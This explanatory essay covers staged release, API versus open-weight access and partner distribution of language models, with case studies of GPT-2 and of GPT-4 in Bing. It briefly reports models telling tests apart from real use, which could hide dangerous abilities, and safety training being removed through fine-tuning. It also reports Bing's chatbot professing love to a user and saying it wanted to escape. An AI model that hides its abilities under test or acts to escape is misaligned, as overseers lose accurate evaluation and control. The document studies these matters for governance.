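# Staged release and partner distribution of frontier language models

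## How a language model is announced, released and distributed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output in response to what a user types. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the company that developed it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

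AI companies seldom make a frontier model available to everyone at once. Their own staff use it first, then perhaps some testers and chosen customers, and many people only ever use it inside another company's product. People use the word "release" for all of these stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines "deployment" as putting a finished system into use and "model release" as giving others access to the underlying model, either as downloadable weights or through an interface. People ordinarily use the two terms interchangeably.

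### From the end of training to retirement

Larch is a hypothetical model from a hypothetical developer, Northfield. Northfield first pre-trains Larch, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to process an enormous body of text and other examples. Post-training then adapts the resulting base model to a purpose, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so training has no natural end date. It ends when Northfield's managers decide to fix a set of weights and build on it, and they may change that decision later.

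Northfield's own programmers start using Larch straight away, which is called internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its successor a year later both point out that outsiders know very little about how any company does this. The date customers first get a model therefore doesn't indicate how long its developer has already been using it.

During the same weeks, Northfield carries out pre-deployment evaluation, in which its staff and outsiders with some form of access look for errors and dangerous abilities. Many developers have a written policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025, and several launched models with extra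 safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Test results before launch do not reliably predict what happens in real use, and models now more often distinguish a test from actual deployment, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

Northfield then writes a system card, its published report on Larch's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. This is typically the last step before deployment. Northfield also writes a shorter launch post with the scores the company most wants people to see. Outsiders need access to the model to check either document, and they may not have it on launch day.

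Larch may go first into limited preview, where only organisations Northfield has selected can use it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety rules, explains that a developer with a small set of customers on a hosted service has more time to find faults and can update or switch off every instance with little disruption. Larch reaches general availability when any customer who accepts the terms may sign up. This is a commercial status and does not mean the model will stay the same. Northfield continues to adjust Larch after complaints and newly found flaws, sometimes with further training.

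When Northfield retires Larch, it moves its customers to a successor and switches Larch off. It can do this only because it kept the weights private. If it had published them, or if someone had stolen and posted them, copies would keep running on other people's machines.

Many models skip some of these steps. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, and OpenAI announced the result without releasing the model.

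### The gradient of release and structured access

Northfield keeps more or less control over Larch depending on the form in which it releases it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options on a six-level scale, using systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. One level is the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers.

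| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or revoke | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or results the developer picks | All use, since all of it is internal | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | A part now, more later | Misuse and research findings between stages | The next stage, but no weights already handed out | GPT-2 |
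| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Users' inputs and outputs | The model, its filters, any user's access | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from software, sometimes fine-tuning (further training on the customer's data) | Activity by account | The same, plus limits on the rate of requests | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Nothing on a user's own machine | Future versions only | Meta's OPT-175B |
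| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Nothing on a user's own machine | Future versions only | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The main divide in release methods is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can block an account, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the whole service. Meta, for example, took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw the copies they hold.

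Staged release doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it is a schedule, whereas hosting, APIs and downloads are forms of access that a developer can offer at different stages. Solaiman classes GPT-2, which OpenAI released one size at a time in 2019, as staged even though anyone can now download it. A schedule can also fail, as it did when Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days in. Solaiman treats gating, the choice between selected users and the general public, as a separate decision, which a developer can combine with a hosted model, an API or a download.

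*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) offers a theory for the options between full release and no release. It treats a model's weights as both information, in a file that people can inspect, copy and alter, and a tool for tasks such as drafting an essay or sorting messages. A developer that hands over the file cannot allow only the good uses, because a recipient who knows enough for those also knows enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model but withheld the final piece of code that produces text. Users could not generate text without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

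Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model without giving them its weights. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as output filters, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants. These controls would do little if users could remove them, so the developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction. It withholds the weights, secures its servers and limits the number of queries, since a customer with enough outputs could train an imitation. With GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (social media posts). It could monitor for violations, cut off violators and change the rules later. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI controlled which files it published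 but could not control how people modified them afterwards.

Offering a model only through an API does not guarantee that its safeguards hold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews experiments in which Zhan and colleagues removed safety training from a closed model through its own fine-tuning service. Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. An API provider can notice such an attempt and close the account, but it cannot do this once someone has downloaded the weights.

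A harder objection to answer is that structured access concentrates power in the developer, who decides who gets what and has a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replies that publishing weights lets people use the model but gives them no say over how others use it. He adds that actors who are already powerful often gain most from a freely available technology. If handcuffs were on general sale, for example, they would still mainly help the police, who may lawfully make arrests with them. This is a fair argument against open weights as a remedy, but it does little to answer the original objection, and Shevlane accepts that only a wider framework of governance would distribute the developer's power. Toh and Jain want regulators and standards bodies, rather than developers, to decide which classes of user may have which capabilities, though this is still only a proposal.

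### Stages, tiers and partners

News coverage can easily blur the differences between three practices. Staged release widens access to a model over time. Tiered access gives different users different versions or safeguards at the same time. Partner distribution makes the model available through another company's cloud service or product.

| From | Who may use Larch | Safeguards | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
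| 3 March | Forty security firms that Northfield chose | Light, so that the firms can study software flaws | Northfield's API |
| 7 April | Any customer who accepts the terms | Default configuration, which blocks much of that work | Northfield's API, and the cloud company Brightwater |
| 5 May | Subscribers to the word processor Quillpad | Default configuration plus Quillpad's own filter | Quillpad |

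The dates show that Larch was released in stages. Access is also tiered, since on 5 May the forty firms still have a version that answers questions it refuses from everyone else. An April headline saying "Larch is now open to all" would be right about the schedule but wrong about the tier, because the public got the default configuration and may never get the one the firms had in March.

A developer can also use any of these practices without the others. For example, it could open a single model to everyone in three steps with the same safeguards throughout, or launch a model on one day through ten cloud platforms.

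The gradient describes one developer's choice about its own interface, so partners complicate it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Release* that customers could reach GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with closed weights, through third parties' APIs as well as the developers' own. When Brightwater is the host, the company that runs Larch for customers, someone has to decide whether Brightwater or Northfield reads the logs and bans abusers, because the term "API access" does not specify this. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that the company deploying a system sometimes understands its use better than the developer does and can more easily foresee how it will fail in that use. This helps the developer only if the company passes the information back.

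Choosing the early users is hard. A developer must vet each applicant, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that prioritizing certain fields of expertise may exclude people whose contributions nobody foresaw.

### What a test is a test of

A benchmark is a standardised test, usually with a numerical result, for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. To run one, a tester puts the model inside a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and retries. The harness can change the score considerably, so two honest testers with the same weights can publish quite different numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a review of 16 ways to improve a model after pre-training, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. These generally used less than 1 per cent of the computing that pre-training took, and raised capabilities about as much as using five times more computing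 for pre-training would have.

It also matters which version of Larch they tested. Northfield may have used one version for the launch post, shipped another in April and replaced it in June under the same name. Solaiman and colleagues note that models and versions behind an API can change without notice. Quillpad's writing assistant is a product that combines whichever version it runs with standing instructions, a filter, an interface and usage logs. The filter alone can give users a distorted idea of how well the model performs. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats safety measures as attributes of the whole system, because the model by itself lacks the context needed to judge whether a use is harmful. On that view, a safety test of Larch is informative for Quillpad's customers but can't replace a test of Quillpad.

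A researcher who has a model's weights can run the same version next year and study its internal workings, which an ordinary interface does not expose. Running a large model is expensive, however. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $200,000 before the servers. An interface is far cheaper to use, and a persistent tester can learn a lot through one. For example, researchers used testing software from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API, though they could do this only while OpenAI gave them access.

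### Five questions for any launch

- What did the developer announce? It may be a result, a model, a particular version or a product, and the announcement may come well before or after anyone can use the thing.
- Who got access, when, and with which safeguards?
- Through whom did they get it: the developer, a cloud host, or a product with another company's name on it?
- Who chose the first users? Usually the developer does, but a partner or a government can have a hand in it, and their reasons may differ.
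- What could outsiders check at the time? With only a launch post they can check whether its claims are consistent. A customer can test the default configuration, and has no way of knowing from that alone whether the developer's published scores came from the same version, in the same harness, under the same safeguards.

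## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released one size at a time

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in a matching style for about a page. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced this version and published a paper and samples of its writing, but released only a much smaller version.

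In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It withheld the training data and training code as well as the weights. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field more time for discussion.

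GPT-2's abilities were slight by today's standards, though the way OpenAI released it has held up better. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. Even on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that anything longer than several paragraphs often descended into gibberish.

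In May 2019 OpenAI began calling its method "staged release". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report, lists four model sizes and their release dates.

| Parameters | Public from | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | A paper and code for generating text |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
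| 774 million | August 2019 | A first version of the report and a model contract for sharing models |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of numbers appear in writing about GPT-2.

### Partners and monitoring

While the larger versions were still private, OpenAI shared them with four research groups. Cornell University studied whether readers believed generated text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise the output of fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

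The standard contract barred partners from using the model commercially or passing it on. Partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. These partners, whom OpenAI had chosen, were the outsiders best placed to examine the full model.

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but nobody writing code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to media attention after the launch, so its own warning may have prompted some of it. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring works for amateurs and moderately skilled programmers but not for state-backed groups, who don't plan in public.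 They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The Middlebury researchers tested one kind of misuse directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist). They generated about 50 texts from each model, using the same opening phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. Each model picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and software that grouped the texts by topic separated them fairly cleanly by ideology. The imitation had lapses. The white supremacist model, for example, produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its sources had quoted such arguments to rebut them. The researchers measured vocabulary and topic, but not whether the texts would recruit anyone.

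### How credible readers found each size

For the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue the opening of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, then asked people recruited online how credible the result was. In the first experiment they selected the best outputs by hand, as a propagandist with some time might do. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) describes discarding stories with bad grammar, factual errors or a wandering subject. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million model credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger models around 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article.

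That experiment measured what each model could do with an editor. For a follow-up, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three model sizes. A program removed stray advertisements and similar debris, but no one chose which stories to use. For each size, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model.

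The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. The full model's best stories did better, though, with 19 readers giving it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author wasn't human.

These numbers are limited because all the stories in the follow-up started from the first sentence of one article, on a subject few readers could check from memory. The respondents were also better educated and more often Democrats than Americans in general. Readers could believe a story without being persuaded by it, and Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that reading the texts did little to change people's views on policy. The researchers disclosed that Brundage worked for OpenAI and that the company had given them early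 access under a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the two rounds. In August, it cited a group of readers in which 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones, and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing models. In November, it said the follow-up made it more inclined to release the full model, because the increase in credibility over the 774-million model was so small. The November reasoning is valid but limited, because it compares each model only with the one already released. A developer that always reasons this way could make a large total change through small steps without ever assessing that total. The follow-up found a larger increase between the 355-million and 774-million models, but the 774-million model was already public when Kreps and McCain reported this in October.

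### Detecting generated text

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it, and releasing the model would matter less. OpenAI's first detector, published in May, used only the words and word pairs in a text. OpenAI tested it on an equal mix of GPT-2 output and human-written web pages, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. When GPT-2 could choose each word from its whole vocabulary, the detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest. When GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes text more coherent and also more uniform, the figures were 97 and 93 per cent.

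The November detector was better. OpenAI built it on RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text rather than writing it, and it recognised the full model's output about 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy depended on how the writer had set up GPT-2, and short texts were harder to detect. A writer could also fine-tune the model to evade detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, an earlier detector's accuracy fell to 76 per cent.

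OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, because even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when most posts are written by people. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgement and information about the account behind a post, such as its writing speed and which other accounts share its IP address.

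### The argument for staged release

OpenAI never set out its case as a formal argument, but its reasoning seems to need four premises:

1. Small versions of a model predict the risks of large ones.
2. The developer and others use the time gained.
3. Nobody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime.
4. The developer can still withhold the last version if the evidence is bad.

If all four hold, releasing a model in steps should do less harm than releasing it all at once, but it will somewhat delay the benefits.

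OpenAI could predict some things about the largest GPT-2 model from the smaller ones. Text became steadily harder to detect as the models grew, and OpenAI found no significant difference between the two largest in their biases about gender, race and religion. However, when given a prompt in Bangla, the largest model replied in Bangla or related languages more often than the smaller ones, though still mostly in nonsense. OpenAI did not need to predict results of this kind, because it had already trained all four models and could test the largest directly.

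Nobody can observe what strangers will do with a model before it is released, so developers have to predict it. GPT-2 provides only weak evidence for such predictions. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as output became more reliable and coherent. If so, we can't infer much about a better model from the lack of interest in a small, erratic one, because spammers may have found the small one useless. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from deployment works best when a developer releases models often, with minor changes each time. The four sizes of GPT-2 fit that description better than many later models do.

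OpenAI used the nine months to build detectors, negotiate four partnerships and publish a contract that others could copy. Meanwhile, programmers and writers used the smaller models for code completion, grammar correction and games, which gave OpenAI some evidence of benefits to weigh against the risks. The results of OpenAI's work were limited, however. The November report has appendices from Cornell and Middlebury but none from Oregon or Texas, and no detector came close to the accuracy OpenAI wanted. OpenAI also hoped the public would use the delay to become more sceptical of what it read, but I know of nothing in its report that measures whether that happened.

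The assumption that nobody else would release an equivalent held for about six months. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had published a full-size model. Some researchers deliberately chose not to publish. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model built to write and detect fake news.

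Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that the two had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted GROVER's code, rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and trained the model on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test sets its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was similar to GPT-2's. That doesn't prove that readers would have found its writing equally credible, but it was close enough to weaken the case for the delay. A casual spammer would not have spent $50,000 on a copy, but after August didn't have to, because one group had made its weights public.

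Gokaslan and colleagues argued that publishing would help the defence because large language models were the best tool for recognising text from other such models. OpenAI's results count against this. Its RoBERTa detector outperformed detectors of the same size built on GPT-2, and researchers could train a detector without access to the full model by using its sample texts, which OpenAI had published in May. Other developers had released even larger models by November, but OpenAI finished its schedule to give the field a test case of a staged release from start to finish. The question of how long a developer's lead lasts became pressing again in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

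In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still lead it to withhold the last version, but it never specified what finding would be bad enough. By November it knew that readers believed the model's text, that extremists could fine-tune the model for propaganda, and that detection was inadequate. It released the last version because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Another company might have stopped on the same evidence. But stopping would have achieved little by then because the Brown copy was already in circulation, and OpenAI could not have recalled the three smaller models. In later staged releases, developers kept the weights on their own servers and varied the users and safeguards instead of the size, so they could still withdraw access after a bad result.

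### The dispute over the announcement

Many researchers objected from the first day. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers reacted largely negatively, believing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. In posts collected by Packt Hub, Mark Riedl called the work good but complained that withholding the model inflated its importance and prevented replication, and Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science.

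In February, critics were right that outsiders could not properly check OpenAI's claims. Outsiders could run the smallest model and read the paper, but they could not test the full model's scores or see how typical OpenAI's hand-picked samples were. Some news outlets had access to a demonstration version. The Brown students later tried several times, without success, to reach the GPT-2 paper's authors about details of the model and its evaluation. Other critics suspected a commercial motive because OpenAI had set up a for-profit division a month after the announcement, as Synced (2019) recalled on 5 November, the day of the final release.

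OpenAI answered that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated how to publish work open to misuse, and that AI researchers needed to start doing the same. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on similar grounds. OpenAI also addressed part of the complaint. In May it published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, which let anyone judge the full model's typical output. In November, nine months after the headlines, it published the weights, which let researchers check the claims properly.

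The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. OpenAI attributed the caution to its old belief that AI would reach human-level ability in a sudden leap, and said it now preferred to learn by deploying models. According to Nolan, Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left OpenAI, replied that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. He said OpenAI had already followed the approach it claimed to have adopted later, because it released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one. He also objected that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release.

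Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 support his account of the motive, since they cite fake news, impersonation and spam as risks. It is harder to settle whether the caution was excessive, because the lack of visible misuse could mean either that GPT-2 was harmless or that the delay and the warnings did some good. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that a developer that waits for visible harm while its models improve exponentially will respond too late, so it needs to understand exactly why the caution over GPT-2 was mistaken before deciding to be less cautious next time.

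## GPT-4 in Bing, 2023: a partner's product before the announcement

GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights, and on 11 June 2020 it opened an API to the model instead. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and an API made it easier to act against misuse.

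The API began as a private beta. Early users included Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had tested GPT-2 for extremist uses. Products built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI asked who would use each product, how open-ended it was and what the customer would do about misuse. OpenAI worried most about products that would let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. It considered a product safer if a person checked the output or the customer limited its topics and length.

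### What Microsoft's licence added

Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. The same day, OpenAI (2020) described a licence for Microsoft's own products and services, and said API customers could carry on as before. OpenAI did not use the word "exclusive", which was easy to misread as the end of everyone else's access. The API ran on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and OpenAI's agreements with other cloud companies came years later.

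A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that it could build the model directly into its products. API customers could write prompts, supply examples and fine-tune the model, but only through OpenAI's service. Microsoft could work with the code directly and presumably change how the model ran without asking OpenAI each time, but neither company published the contract.

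Neither announcement mentioned a review of Microsoft's products like the one API customers had to pass. Both covered only GPT-3, so they do not show the terms on which Microsoft received GPT-4 two years later.

### Five weeks with an unnamed model

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. It opened the chatbot as a limited preview and chose whom to admit from a waiting list. Within about a week it was testing the chatbot with what it called a select set of people in more than 169 countries. According to Neowin, Microsoft would say only that Bing used the company's own "Prometheus" model and an unnamed next-generation model from OpenAI. Many people guessed that the OpenAI model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

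Some users soon reported hostile or erratic conversations. The best known was a two-hour exchange that left Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, "deeply unsettled", as Mollman (2023) reported. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved Roose, that he was not happily married and that it wanted to escape the search engine, according to Fortune (2023).

Roose's column appeared on the morning of 16 February. GeekWire noted that Microsoft had published its own account of the problem the night before. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft reported that 71 per cent of users' ratings of the AI-written answers were positive. It also acknowledged that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended.

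Two days later Microsoft limited how long people could talk to the chatbot. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* set the limits in turns, each made up of one question and one reply. It said most users found their answers within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft then raised the limits in steps.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
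|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in the year | 30 | 300 |

The first two dates follow from Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, which places the first cap on a Friday and the increase on the next Tuesday. The article gives the daily limit as 50 conversations, but the limit in Microsoft's post is clearly 50 turns. Digital Trends and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the later increases.

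On 14 March OpenAI announced GPT-4. The same day Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed that Bing had been running it. In a post that GeekWire quoted, he told anyone who had used the preview since it opened five weeks earlier that they had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". Microsoft ended the waiting list on 4 May, when it moved Bing from limited to open preview (Microsoft, 2023).

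The partner (Microsoft) rather than the developer (OpenAI) set the stages of the release and chose the first users. People were also using GPT-4 in a finished product before either company had told them which model it was.

### What could have caused the behaviour

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the product's safeguards, describes the model's input at each turn as the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's term for its standing instructions to the model. Separate classifiers checked messages and replies, and could block a reply or divert the conversation. Any of these inputs or classifiers could have affected what Roose saw, as could the model's training.

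The metaprompt probably explains the name Sydney, which was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. Standing instructions can also affect tone, so a chatbot told to defend its answers or keep its rules secret may seem stubborn or evasive to users. It is harder to see how instructions alone would produce a declaration of love.

Search results could also have contributed to the problem. Microsoft used them to ground replies in published information, though it admitted that the model sometimes added claims they did not contain. But whatever Bing retrieved also became part of the model's input. Once newspapers had written about Sydney, a user's question about Sydney could lead Bing to retrieve those stories, and the model might then imitate the behavior they described. Since the stories appeared after the behavior began, they could only have prolonged it.

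Microsoft mainly blamed long conversations. It thought the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. This is plausible because the model's input includes the conversation so far, so after an hour of emotional exchanges it is continuing an emotional dialogue. The explanation also fits the Roose case, but it doesn't show why long conversations made this model declare its love rather than just become dull. Long conversations may simply reveal a tendency that comes from training.

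Outsiders knew least about how the model was trained. Mehdi's post described it as "customized for search", which could mean that it had been trained further or only that it had been given instructions and a search tool. Some commentators suspected that Microsoft had received GPT-4 before OpenAI finished its safety training and then tuned it separately. Neither company published enough to settle this at the time.

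To separate these causes, a tester would have to change one part at a time, for instance by running the same model without the metaprompt or using the same metaprompt with a different model. Microsoft and OpenAI could do this, but outsiders could only use the finished product, which Microsoft said it was changing daily. If hostile replies became rarer after the caps were introduced on 17 February, the cause could have been the shorter conversations or any of the other changes Microsoft made that month. After the March announcement, paying users of OpenAI's ChatGPT could try GPT-4 without Bing's instructions and search results. This helped only a little because they got a later version, so a difference in behaviour could have come from the version or from the product.

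Microsoft began testing GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, before the launch. They tried to make it produce harmful replies, at first without added safeguards. Other teams then tried to break the Bing product. Microsoft also automated part of the testing. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Microsoft refined the labelling guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. The document reports no scores from these tests, and it lists the trouble with long conversations as something Microsoft learned during the preview.

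This can be read as support for staged release. Microsoft found a fault while access was still limited, and could respond ten days after launch because it ran the service itself. Mehdi had argued that nobody can build the perfect product in a laboratory. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of companies testing products on the public when they should have held them back until they were safe. I think Mehdi is right about uses that no tester would imagine, but a paid tester could have held a two-hour conversation with the product before launch.

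### What OpenAI reported and withheld

OpenAI published a technical report with GPT-4 on 14 March. It gave the model's results on many exams, including a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing used for training, how it assembled the training data, and the training method. It had disclosed far more about GPT-2, describing that model from the start even though it held back the larger weights for nine months.

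The report gave more detail about safety. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful or faulty output from the model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to respond to requests for content that OpenAI's rules disallowed. In many of the examples in the accompanying system card, the launch version refused dangerous prompts that an early version had complied with. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the outside testers, told the Financial Times (2023) that the model's early advice on attacking military computer systems was more detailed than she had expected, but she and other security testers found that its responses became considerably safer during the testing.

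In its launch post, OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and better behaved. Counted back from the 14 March launch, that period began in September 2022 and included all five weeks of the Bing preview. The work therefore came before the release only if "release" meant OpenAI's own launch. Microsoft used the word in the same way, dating GPT-4's public release to March in a document about Bing, which had been using the model since February.

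The safety results therefore applied to the March version, while Bing's first users had an early one. The report did not cover how much safety training Bing's version had received, which mattered because OpenAI had shown that early and late versions could respond very differently. OpenAI thanked the Bing team in the report for help with safe deployment, but did not analyse the hostile conversations, the best-known evidence of how GPT-4 behaved with the public.

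The system card also describes a study in which OpenAI asked forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect racing, the risk that companies cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would both reduce the risk. By the time OpenAI published these forecasts, Microsoft had relaunched Bing with the model at a press event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke.

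### The earlier test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a *New York Times* article (republished by the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had bypassed the board. According to Kokotajlo, Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

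Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said only that the company was proud of its safety record.

Microsoft later withdrew the main part of its denial. The company has confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, which was summarising an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. The investigation also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Indian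 launch was a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its own safety processes, Courthouse News reported.

Microsoft's confirmation makes it reasonable to accept that the company tested GPT-4 on Indian users before the February launch. The evidence that nobody approved the test is weaker, because it comes mainly from former OpenAI employees and Kokotajlo's account was second-hand. Shaw also mentioned a predecessor body, so the joint board may not have existed in its later form in 2022. In that case, Microsoft may have bypassed an earlier, less formal arrangement, which would be a smaller breach of procedure but no more reassuring about oversight.

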